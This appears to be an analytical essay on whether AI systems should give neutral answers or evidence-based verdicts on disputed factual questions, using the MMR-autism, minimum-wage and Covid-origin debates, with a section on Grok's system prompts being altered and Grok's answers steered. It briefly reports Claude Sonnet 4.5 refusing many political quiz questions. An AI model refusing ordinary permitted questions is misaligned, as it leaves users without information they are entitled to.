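# The objection that neutral AI answers entrench error through false balance

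## What counts as a neutral answer, and what fallibility has to do with it

When the public disagrees about a factual question, developers have to choose whether their AI system states which side the evidence favours or stays neutral and leaves the reader to decide. One argument for neutrality is that developers and their models are fallible, and a confident wrong answer that reaches millions of people could become hard to correct. Critics object that a neutral answer may also help an existing mistake persist, by treating a weak position as a serious contender or leaving out a conclusion the evidence supports.

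The strength of each side's case depends on the question. Three questions will serve as test cases: whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and where SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, came from.

### Three disputed questions

Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is a settled factual question, meaning that the evidence strongly favours one answer, whether or not the public disputes it. How to tell that a question is settled is a separate problem. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. After adjustment for age, sex, family history and other risk factors, the rate of autism diagnoses among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a margin of error from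 0.85 to 1.02. These results are inconsistent with a large increase in risk. Critics of earlier research had suggested that the vaccine might trigger autism only in susceptible children, so the team also looked at children with an autistic brother or sister. They found no significant increase in that group, though it was small and the margin of error for the ratio was wide (0.71 to 1.87). In 2026 researchers at the University of Washington found no association in the records of more than 2.5 million American children, according to Technology Networks' *No Link Between MMR Vaccine and Autism, Study Finds*.

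The public dispute continues regardless, and in the United States it has official backing. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, replaced its web page on the subject. FactCheck.org criticised the change in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. On the new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC says the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". It acknowledges that expert reviews found no association for the MMR vaccine, with a high strength of evidence, but criticises the studies behind those reviews. The CDC has a better point about other vaccines, since in 2012 the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine inadequate to accept or reject a link. "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" and "Do vaccines cause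 autism?" are therefore different questions, and researchers have studied the MMR vaccine far more directly. In August 2026 President Trump suggested that splitting the MMR shot into separate vaccines would reduce autism, but McDonald (2026), in *Trump's False MMR Vaccine Claims*, found no evidence for this.

The evidence on the minimum wage is mixed. Economists often express its effect on jobs as an own-wage elasticity. *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (Dube and Zipperer, 2025) defines this as the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage, when a minimum-wage rise causes both. If a rise lifts a group's average pay by 10 percent and the elasticity is −0.13, the group loses 1.3 percent of its jobs. An elasticity of −0.13 is the median across the 72 published studies that Dube and Zipperer (2024) collected in *Own-Wage Elasticity*.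 They consider this a fairly modest effect, with job losses canceling about 13 percent of the potential gain in earnings.

Other economists dispute the finding that raising the minimum wage causes little or no job loss. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) re-examined two prominent publications that had reported this result. They used the same data sources and the same kind of design, which compares states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not, and generally found significant losses. Much of the difference depends on how jobs are measured. The earlier publication measured them as a share of each state's changing population, and if people leave a state faster than jobs disappear, that share rises even though there are fewer jobs. Economists also disagree about what the research literature as a whole shows, which Neumark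 and Shirley (2021) found puzzling in *Myth or Measurement*.

The origin of SARS-CoV-2 is still unsettled. The virus may have passed to people from an infected animal or escaped in a research-related accident. Nobody has identified the animal population that carried it or shown that a laboratory held it before the outbreak. Specialists who favor either explanation do so without conclusive evidence.

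### Five answers to the vaccine question

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. It might produce any of these answers.

1. A refusal: "I don't take positions on vaccine controversies. Please speak to your doctor."
2. An equal-sided summary: "Opinions differ. Some people believe the MMR vaccine can trigger autism, and they point to the rise in diagnoses. Others believe it is safe, and they point to studies that found no link. You may want to look at both sides and decide for yourself."
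3. A summary weighted by evidence: "Some people believe the MMR vaccine can trigger autism, and they point to the rise in diagnoses. Others believe it is safe. Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism, covering over 5.6 million people, and found no link. The studies that do report a link are much weaker."
4. A calibrated verdict: "No. Very large studies have found autism no more common in children who had the MMR vaccine than in children who did not. Such studies cannot exclude a tiny effect, or one confined to a very rare group of children, but there is no good evidence of either. If several careful studies found a higher rate among vaccinated children, this answer would have to change."
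5. An overconfident verdict: "No. Science has proved beyond all doubt that no vaccine has ever contributed to a single case of autism, and no future discovery could change that."

A verdict is an answer that identifies the position the evidence supports. The last two answers are verdicts, and so is UC Davis Health's (2026) statement to families that its specialists had evaluated the evidence and concluded that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. A neutral answer gives no verdict. It can be a refusal, a list of the sides, or a report of the debate without a conclusion. The refusal and both summaries are neutral in this sense.

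Only the equal-sided summary is falsely balanced, meaning that it presents positions as comparably credible when the evidence for them is very unequal. Each sentence in it is true, but the summary misleads because it gives one belief and one piece of support for each side without telling the parent that one piece of support is far stronger than the other. The refusal cannot be falsely balanced because it presents no positions. It does withhold, meaning that it leaves out a well-supported conclusion the answerer could have stated.

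The weighted summary is a borderline case. It too withholds a conclusion, but it includes a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers how much evidence or expert agreement each side has. (The figures come from a statement by the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted in Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*.) A parent who reads it can easily infer the verdict. It is worth distinguishing from the equal-sided summary because someone who wants AI to stay neutral and someone who worries about false balance could both accept it.

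Weighing evidence takes more than counting studies. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee drew on 31 studies when it reviewed vaccines and autism in late 2025, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. CP24's *WHO reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that twenty found no link and eleven suggested one. The eleven had major flaws, however, and in WHO's *Vaccines, thiomersal and autism spectrum disorder* the reviewers rated the studies reporting a link as very weak evidence with a high risk of bias. A chatbot that gave only the count would be accurate, but it would create another form of false balance by making the evidence look split about two to one.

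Whether an answer is falsely balanced depends on the evidence as well as the wording. A summary that gives each side equal weight could be fair for the origin of SARS-CoV-2, and also for the minimum-wage literature if it reported what each camp has found. On an open question, a careful answer may sound neutral, such as "the evidence does not decide between these." Unlike a bare list of positions, that answer includes an assessment of how much the evidence shows.

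### Confidence, revision and entrenchment

Both verdicts on the MMR vaccine begin with "no" but differ in almost everything else. A statement is calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often such statements prove true. If someone makes a hundred claims with 90 percent confidence in each, about ninety should be correct. The overconfident verdict is not calibrated, even though "no" is the right answer to the parent's question. It expresses more certainty than any study of this kind can provide, and it extends the claim from the MMR vaccine to every vaccine, where the research is thinner in places.

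A revisable verdict comes with its reasons, is open to challenge, and changes when the evidence changes. The calibrated sample includes a finding that would overturn it, whereas the overconfident one rules out any such finding. But wording alone does not make a verdict revisable, because somebody has to notice the new evidence and change the system's answers.

A mistake becomes entrenched when it gets harder to correct, not merely when people believe it. A father might hear from a neighbour that the MMR vaccine causes autism, then drop the idea at the next doctor's appointment. His belief was false but never entrenched. It would have become harder to correct if it had made him distrust the doctor, or if every source he turned to had repeated it. Showing that an answer misleads people therefore does not show that the mistake will last.

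### Facts, values and what "neutral" usually means

Factual questions are about how things are, and evidence bears on their answers. Evidence alone cannot answer value questions, which are about what is good, fair or worth what is given up for it. Political questions often contain both. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would be lost and how much pay would rise. It also depends on how many lost jobs, if any, are acceptable in exchange for better pay for other workers.

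Neumark (2026), in *Minimum Wage*, describes a trade-off in which some workers gain pay while others lose jobs, hours or the chance of a first job. An opinion article in The Sling accepts, for the sake of argument, an estimate that employment in California's fast-food sector fell by 2.7 percent after the state raised the sector's minimum wage, and still considers the policy a win for workers. Two readers could agree on the 2.7 percent and disagree about whether the policy was worth it. The article also counts the remaining 97.3 percent of workers as having benefited, which is true only if they did not lose hours. An AI system could take a position on the job figures, point out this easily missed assumption about hours, and stay neutral on whether the gain justifies the loss. Similarly, the settled answer about the MMR vaccine does not determine whether a government should make vaccination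 a condition of attending school.

Much of the research on neutral AI concerns politics in general, where facts and values are mixed. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that developers can only approximate it. The paper describes several ways to approximate it within a single answer. A system can refuse to answer, or it can avoid the question by supplying a related fact, as when a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the system gives the age range of schoolchildren. It can also set out all reasonable viewpoints, or give a slanted answer and label the slant. The paper warns that setting out opposing viewpoints equally can turn into "both-sidesism", which this report calls false balance.

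Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a test instead of a list of methods. Developers would survey people on each side of a controversy, ask whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, and choose the answer that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. An answer could persuade people, or even contain a verdict, and still pass if those on the losing side felt fairly represented. Stray's sense of "neutral" is therefore wider than the one used here, in which a neutral answer is one without a verdict. Stray also supposes that a user who believes in a flat earth should see the best arguments for it, in the hope that the user will find the arguments for a round earth more convincing.

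The reasons for neutrality differ between facts and values too. Stray argues that no product designer could define the correct moral stance on every issue in every culture, which is a reason for restraint about values. Fisher and colleagues list respect for people's autonomy among the moral reasons for neutrality, and add that it is difficult to know which viewpoint is best. Only this last reason applies directly to a factual question like the one about the MMR vaccine, and the fallibility argument develops it.

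### The fallibility argument and the objection to it

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers and their models make mistakes about disputed factual questions, and they cannot always tell which of their answers are the mistaken ones.
2. If an AI system gives verdicts on such questions, some of those verdicts will therefore be wrong.
3. A widely used system gives much the same answer to millions of people, so one wrong verdict spreads much further than one person's mistake.
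4. A mistake that spreads this way can become entrenched.
5. A neutral answer carries much less of this risk, because it endorses no position that could prove false.
6. So AI systems should give neutral answers to disputed factual questions.

The objection is that neutral answers, like wrong verdicts, can help a mistake survive, either by treating a weak position as a serious possibility or by withholding a well-supported conclusion. The fact that developers and models make mistakes is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer neutral answers to verdicts.

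Someone who raises this objection can accept the first four steps. The objection is to the fifth, which compares the risks of two kinds of answer although the earlier steps describe the risks of only one.

This exchange leads to three positions. Defenders of neutrality hold that wrong verdicts from AI are the greater danger, so the system should leave conclusions to its users. Proponents of the false-balance objection hold that neutral answers also preserve mistakes, so fallibility doesn't settle the question in favour of neutrality. A third group holds that fallibility favours calibrated verdicts that can be revised. When a parent asks about the MMR vaccine, the first group would accept the refusal or either summary, the second would object to the refusal and the equal-sided summary, and the third would recommend the calibrated "no". The three positions differ much less in practice on the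 origin of SARS-CoV-2.

Supporters and critics of the objection disagree about how balanced answers affect readers, and about whether AI systems following their developers' written rules produce false balance often enough to matter. They also disagree about who should decide that a question is settled, and about whether anyone can keep an AI system's verdicts calibrated and correct those that turn out to be wrong.

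## The case that AI should stay neutral because its mistakes would spread and last

Defenders of neutrality start from the fact that developers cannot check every answer. Stray points out that a system with many users must answer thousands or millions of controversial questions that nobody foresaw, so its default way of answering has to be right. Any verdict it gives could be wrong, including those no employee will ever read.

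Defenders also see an asymmetry between the two kinds of failure. A reader who gets no verdict still has an open question and may look further, while a reader who gets a wrong verdict has a reason to stop looking. (The worry about presuming an opinion true goes back at least to John Stuart Mill.)

How large this asymmetry must be to justify neutrality depends on how often verdicts are wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a verdict is wrong, *B* the good that a right verdict does compared with a neutral answer, and *L* the harm that a wrong one does. Giving the verdict is better on average when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*. If *p* is 2 percent, neutrality is better only if a wrong verdict does more than 49 times as much harm as a right one does good. If *p* is 30 percent, a little over twice as much is enough. Defenders of neutrality must therefore show either that verdicts are unreliable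 or that mistakes are unusually harmful, and for AI they mostly argue the second.

### A wrong doctor and a wrong chatbot

A popular chatbot reaches far more people than any individual expert, such as a doctor or economist. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google, though the two companies measure activity differently.

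However, an AI's wide reach is a weaker argument for neutrality than it seems, because reach multiplies the good done by right verdicts as well as the harm done by wrong ones. Suppose a hundred doctors each advise 10,000 parents, and each doctor has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about some question. On average, 100,000 of the million parents hear a wrong answer. If one chatbot with the same 10 percent chance of being wrong advised all the parents instead, the average would still be 100,000.

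The doctors and the chatbot are wrong equally often, but their mistakes are distributed differently. If the hundred doctors err independently, about ten will be wrong and the other ninety can contradict them. The chatbot has a one in ten chance of misleading all million parents at once, and otherwise misleads none. A parent who follows the majority of eleven independent doctors goes wrong about three times in 10,000, but one who asks the chatbot eleven times and gets the same answer each time still goes wrong one time in ten. People often discover a mistake by noticing that two sources disagree, so correlated errors can become entrenched more easily.

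How consistent AI answers are across users depends on the topic. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, using scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's system mirrored each user's politics, while xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change, the one topic in the audit with ample scientific evidence, most systems kept the same position for every user. This gives some support to the premise that millions of people get the same factual verdict, but only on a question where that verdict is very unlikely to be wrong.

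Competition between AI companies could limit how far each mistake spreads if their systems made different mistakes, but they may not. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Americans rated AI answers on contentious political topics. The raters saw a left-wing slant in every major model except Google's Gemini. A shared slant on questions of value doesn't prove shared errors of fact, but similar training material could produce both. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that a large share of that material comes from Reddit and Wikipedia.

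People may also hear less from other sources. Brookings cites research in which people clicked on fewer web links when a search gave them an AI summary. Most chatbot conversations are also private, so nobody else can object to a mistake, whereas a newspaper's rivals and readers can all see the mistakes it prints. The exception is the social network X, where users call on the chatbot Grok in public threads. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 of these exchanges and found that people often wanted to verify a claim or get help in a debate. Other users can challenge Grok's answers there, although the same chatbot is being used to settle a very large number of arguments.

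An unexplained "no" from an AI system is more dangerous than one from a family doctor because of the system's reach, the correlation among its answers and the privacy of its conversations. These are much weaker reasons for the system to withhold its conclusion. Correlated answers make disagreement harder to see, but a system that gives its conclusion can still show some of that disagreement by naming those who disagree, giving their best evidence and saying what finding would overturn the conclusion. The argument for withholding the conclusion altogether gets stronger as *p*, the probability that the conclusion is wrong, rises. It is therefore a good argument on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 but a poor one on the MMR vaccine.

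### Three confident verdicts that did not hold

The hundred independent doctors are an idealisation. Human experts share textbooks, committees and assumptions, and they sometimes make the same mistakes. Defenders of neutrality can cite several confident official or expert verdicts that had to be reversed or reopened.

On 28 March 2020 WHO tweeted, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which put much more emphasis on washing hands and keeping a metre apart than on ventilation. A WHO brief from the same days cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that had not reported airborne transmission. But a route of transmission can go unreported because nobody has looked for it. In early April specialists led by the physicist Lidia Morawska urged WHO to reconsider, and in July Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time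 to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19* with the support of 239 scientists. Days later WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It went further in April 2021, and in December 2021, almost 21 months after the tweet, it used the word "airborne" for everyday spread on its public page about transmission. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's departing chief scientist, said in November 2022 that WHO should have called the virus airborne much earlier.

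A chatbot that repeated WHO's March 2020 claim that COVID-19 was not airborne would have spread the mistake. A summary of both positions would have done better, at least once specialists had spoken up. A refusal would have left people without advice during an epidemic. A modest verdict would have been best, such as "Close contact is the clearest risk, but nobody has ruled out spread through the air, so open a window." WHO's error was to turn missing evidence into a flat denial, and a chatbot can avoid that error while still drawing conclusions.

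The second case concerns where the virus came from. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning as conspiracy theories any suggestion that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. On 8 February 2021, Facebook added the claim that the disease was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it would remove. On 30 March 2021, a joint WHO-China mission called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, but WHO's director-general said the same day that all hypotheses remained open. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that accidental release from a laboratory and natural spillover both remained viable. On 26 May, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report on the question within 90 days, and Facebook said it would stop removing the claim.

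Neutrality would have helped here. The evidence at the time did not justify Facebook's rule, whatever the virus's origin turns out to be. The rule was also blunt, since a natural virus could escape from a laboratory, and a reader who saw posts disappear would hardly have distinguished that possibility from the claim that the virus was manufactured. But a calibrated answer would have helped just as much, because on an open question it is nearly the same as a neutral one. Facebook also removed other people's posts, which an AI system does not do when it gives its own view and describes the alternative.

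The last case, the cause of stomach ulcers, is much older. For most of the twentieth century doctors blamed ulcers on acid, stress and diet. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, which helped convince doctors that bacteria could not live in the stomach. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, and a disciplinary committee fined him in 1968. In Perth, Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall grew them in 1982. In a 1984 *Lancet* paper on 100 patients, they reported the bacteria in almost everyone who had an ulcer. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Clinical trials corrected the error by showing that killing the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter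 pylori*, kept ulcers from returning. In February 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Even so, a 1997 CDC survey found that most Americans still thought stress caused ulcers, and only about a quarter named a bacterial infection. This is entrenchment in the full sense, because the mistake persisted after the people who made it had corrected it.

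Whether a neutral answer would have helped depends on the year. In 1975, a list of the proposed causes of ulcers would have included acid, stress and spicy food, but probably not bacteria, because hardly anyone held that view. In 1986, patients would have learned of a promising idea from such a list. By 1996, the list would have put a refuted theory beside a proven treatment. In a 2004 *Skeptical Inquirer* article, the physician Kimball Atwood disputed the story that the medical profession stubbornly resisted the idea. He argued that scientists took it seriously quite early and needed about a decade to test it. If he is right, people who doubted the idea in 1984 were reasonable to wait for trials, as long as they didn't rule it out.

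Someone trying to show that experts fail would pick these three cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often experts fail. That estimate would require listing confident verdicts in advance and following them for decades, including the many that never made news because they held. The cases do establish that *p* is above zero even for large institutions with good scientists. In each case, the claim was stronger than the evidence behind it. This is a strong reason to avoid overconfidence, but it is a reason to avoid verdicts in general only if people, or AI systems, cannot tell which of their verdicts are overconfident.

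### When one company can change the answer

WHO took 21 months to publicly change its position. An AI developer can change a chatbot's answer overnight by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user's question. This makes honest corrections faster, but it also means that a verdict that reaches millions of people may reflect what the chatbot's owner wanted said that week. Most of the documented examples involve Grok.

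In February 2025 xAI had to explain why Grok's instructions shielded Musk from claims that he spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and reviewers had reportedly missed the change (The Decoder, 2025). On 14 May someone altered the prompt again, and for some hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had got round its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

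xAI itself made the changes that summer. Over the 4 July weekend, it instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and antisemitic posts praising Hitler followed, according to PolitiFact. Fortune (2025) reported an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In an even more direct case described by Brookings, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

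*The New York Times* tried to measure how Grok's answers had shifted by asking it 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one question with a large factual part, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the mid-May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. In between, Musk had complained about a reply that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Counting incidents and counting deaths can give different results, which is another reason to distrust a one-line answer. FlowingData (2025) quotes the *Times* as finding that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but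 about a third had moved to the left. The owner could therefore strongly influence the answers but not control each one. A version sold to businesses without those instructions gave much more neutral answers.

Influence can also arise without an explicit order. The Decoder (2025) reported in July that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts when users asked what it thought about a disputed subject, and that xAI had to add an instruction that answers should not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. Most audits would miss this change because the model's average position stayed flat. Timoneda objects more generally that developers can alter this kind of political speech without notice and that nobody outside checks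 its content.

These episodes give defenders of neutrality a better argument than honest error does. Although a careful company may learn to estimate how often it is wrong, its users have no way to estimate how often it will be tempted to interfere with the answers. If the company publicly committed to giving no verdicts, some interference would at least be easy to spot, because any verdict would break that commitment.

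However, the company that makes a model also controls whether it stays neutral. By the end of the summer, Grok no longer refused to compare left-wing and right-wing violence. Claude changed in the opposite direction. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused political quiz questions far more often than the previous version. Anthropic was open about its aims, and Fortune (2025) described its new instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms, but users had no more say in that change than in xAI's. A company can also interfere without making its model give a verdict, since the February instruction to Grok worked by leaving something out.

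The risk of exposure would restrain an owner who wanted to interfere. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and *Don't Change My View* (2025) used the Grok 4 prompt to test a method for detecting ideological steering from a system's answers alone. It compared the original prompt with a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, realistic prompts, though the bias tested was deliberate and fairly heavy. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) warns that after Grok's very visible failures, the next change could be too subtle for anyone to notice. Until outsiders can reliably detect such changes, there is a respectable case for developers to withhold verdicts on questions in which they have a stake. That case doesn't apply to whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, because readers can check a chatbot's "no" against published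 studies from several countries.

### What neutrality would require on a factual question

Checking whether developers have kept a promise of neutrality requires a clear definition of neutrality. Stray's proposal, maximum equal approval, now has a formal version and a large test. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each possible answer two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, for how far people on each side approve of it. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂.

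Suppose one answer to a question about gun control scores 0.80 with one side and 0.40 with the other, a second scores 0.65 with both, and a third scores 0.50 with both. The second is the neutral answer. The first is on the frontier but favors one side. The third also scores equally with both, but it is off the frontier because both sides prefer the second. An evasive answer that annoys both sides equally would therefore not count as neutral, because a better answer would please both more.

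Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed policies. An answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs won on 60 percent of the issues, and no other kind of answer won on more than 15 percent. The researchers deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions like whether the climate is changing, so the result is not evidence that a paragraph for each side is the right reply to a parent asking about autism.

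On factual questions, their version of neutrality allows more of a verdict than the word suggests. They argue that a system that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds, and that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people. They reply to the objection that approval is different from truth by suggesting that people will mark down misleading arguments from their opponents, which should push answers towards accuracy. They leave this as a hypothesis for future work. It is plausible where both camps can recognise a bad argument, but it looks weaker where one camp sincerely trusts bad studies, because its members may disapprove of any answer that calls those studies bad. The easiest way to raise their approval would then be to drop the most useful sentence in the answer, the statement of where the weight of evidence lies.

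Choosing which sides to include raises a similar difficulty. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it. If there is room for four positions, any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up a quarter of the population would earn one. This represents people fairly and may be the best available method for questions of value. Applied to questions of fact, however, it would have excluded the correct bacterial theory of ulcers in 1980, when almost no one supported it.

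Fisher and colleagues argue, on philosophical and technical grounds, that developers can only approximate neutrality. Philosophically, neutrality itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. On the technical side, the people who choose the training data and rate the answers bring their own biases. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so it could be neutral on average but slanted in a given conversation. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they offer eight ways to approximate it.

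Four of the eight concern whole systems or the whole market instead of a single answer, and two of those address the fear of shared mistakes. "Uniform neutrality" means giving equivalent answers whoever is asking. A chatbot that told every parent "no, and here is the evidence" would meet that standard while giving a verdict. "Neutrality through diversity" means having many systems with different biases, so that users can compare them. If it worked, it would restore the independence of the hundred doctors without requiring any system to withhold a verdict. Fisher and colleagues concede that it does not exist yet, since most current models lean the same way, and that contradictory answers might confuse people.

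Fisher and colleagues also sketch a decision tree for choosing between the techniques. When someone asks for information and the facts are uncontested, as with where to vote, the system should just answer. When the facts are "contested or debated", it should consider whether the user is asking in good faith, and it should answer a sincere question about a conspiracy theory with a survey of the viewpoints. The response therefore depends on what counts as contested. They acknowledge that the question whether humans cause climate change fits the tree badly because people will interpret its branches differently. The MMR question has the same problem, because the answer is disputed among the public but not in the evidence. The tree could lead to a plain "no" or a list of views, depending on how it is read. Their argument that perfect neutrality is impossible is a good reason for a developer to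 admit to bias, but not to withhold a well-supported fact.

### Losing the readers who most need the answer

A developer could be confident of a verdict, honest about it and open to inspection, and still have a practical reason to withhold it. People stop consulting a source they think is on the other side. If parents who distrust the MMR vaccine decide that a chatbot is partisan, they will go elsewhere, perhaps to a system built to please them, and the chatbot's correct answer will reach mainly people who already agree with it.

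Stray and colleagues centre their theory on an idea from research on conflict mediation, that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one source that everybody uses than several that rival camps use against each other. Such rival sources already exist. When Brookings tested Arya, a chatbot from the conservative network Gab, it gave conservative answers to almost every question and scored at the far right on a Pew Research Center quiz.

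Some evidence suggests that readers want neutral answers. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, and Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, notes that developers can often prompt a model into a more neutral stance that more users trust. But these findings come from topics such as the death penalty, which Hall chose because they have no clear right answer. A reader could dislike a chatbot that takes sides on executions and still want a straight answer about a vaccine. Hall makes the same distinction, saying that when the evidence is overwhelming, a truth-seeking system should say so. Hall's example of neutrality gone wrong is Gemini, which in February 2024 would not say whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had done more harm to society.

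Neutrality may not earn much trust either. Stray and colleagues cite the hostile media effect, the well-replicated tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Some of their participants disliked the balanced answers because they included the other side at all, and one wrote that opponents of school vouchers were right and there was nothing to balance. Saying "opinions differ" may insult a parent who is sure that the vaccine caused a child's autism and seem cowardly to one who has read the Danish study.

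The argument from trust is strongest when applied across questions, because readers judge a source as a whole. A chatbot that volunteers its opinion on abortion may lose a conservative parent's trust before the subject of vaccines comes up. That is a good reason for developers to keep the system quiet about values, and a reason to have it explain factual verdicts patiently and without scorn for those who doubt them. But the purpose of keeping readers' trust is to be able to tell them true and useful things, and a system that also withholds its well-supported conclusions defeats that purpose.

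## The reply that neutral answers also preserve mistakes

Critics of neutrality argue that withholding a conclusion wastes the reader's trust. They also argue that neutral answers can preserve mistakes, so developers' fallibility is no reason to prefer neutral answers.

1. Many people who ask about a disputed factual question already hold a mistaken belief about it, or will soon hear one from someone else.
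2. An answer without a verdict gives these people an impression of how the sides compare, or it leaves them with the belief they brought.
3. When the evidence strongly favours one side, a neutral answer can therefore help a mistake survive.
4. A widely used system gives its neutral answers to millions of people, just as it would its verdicts.
5. Developers and models can also be wrong in deciding that a question is open, or which positions to mention.
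6. So the fact that they make mistakes is not by itself a reason to prefer neutral answers to verdicts.

This reply disputes the fifth step of the fallibility argument, which says that a neutral answer carries much less risk of entrenching a mistake. That step assumes that withholding a verdict doesn't affect what people believe. The assumption is doubtful for a summary that gives both sides equal weight, because readers may take the equal treatment as evidence. It may be true of a refusal, but then a parent who already holds a mistaken belief will still hold it afterward.

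Suppose 200 of every 1,000 parents who ask believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and a verdict persuades half of those who did not already agree with it. A refusal leaves 200 parents mistaken, a correct "no" leaves 100, and a wrong "yes" leaves 600. On average, a verdict leaves fewer parents mistaken than a refusal if its chance of being wrong is below 20 percent, the share of parents who were mistaken to begin with. More generally, a verdict helps on average if the system is wrong less often than the people who consult it. If *w* is the share already mistaken, *s* the share a verdict persuades and *p* the chance that it is wrong, a verdict leaves an average share of *w* − *s*(*w* − *p*) mistaken, which is less than *w* whenever *p* is less than *w*.

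Defenders of neutrality can fairly reply that this calculation counts mistaken people but leaves out how long their mistakes last, and that a thousand scattered errors may be easier to correct than one error a chatbot repeats to everybody. The calculation also treats mistaken people as no harder to persuade than anyone else, an optimistic assumption about parents who have made up their minds. The objection has a gap too, since a mistake can survive without becoming harder to correct. A single refusal probably doesn't entrench an error, but years of coverage that gives both sides equal space might, if people come to think that the experts will never agree.

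### Keeping a mistake going without endorsing it

Audiences may take equal space as a sign of equal evidence. In October 2009 *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news programme, covered press claims that a vaccine against human papilloma virus, a cause of cervical cancer, had killed a girl. The introduction made clear that experts dismissed the idea, but the programme then set a family doctor who opposed mainstream advice on vaccines against a specialist in children's immunology. The geneticist Steve Jones, who assessed the broadcaster's output for the BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011), thought the item well balanced as journalism. He worried that the doctor's eloquence might have led some parents to refuse the vaccine, though he had no evidence that it did. The item opened with something close to a verdict, and the one-against-one format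 then weakened that message by giving both sides equal standing.

If people do read balance like this, its effect depends on what they believed before, and it does the most damage on questions that most people already have right. A parent who trusted the vaccine becomes less sure of something true, but a parent convinced that it kills also becomes less sure, which is an improvement. In 1997, when most Americans still blamed stress for ulcers, an article that gave stress and bacteria equal space would have moved many readers closer to the truth.

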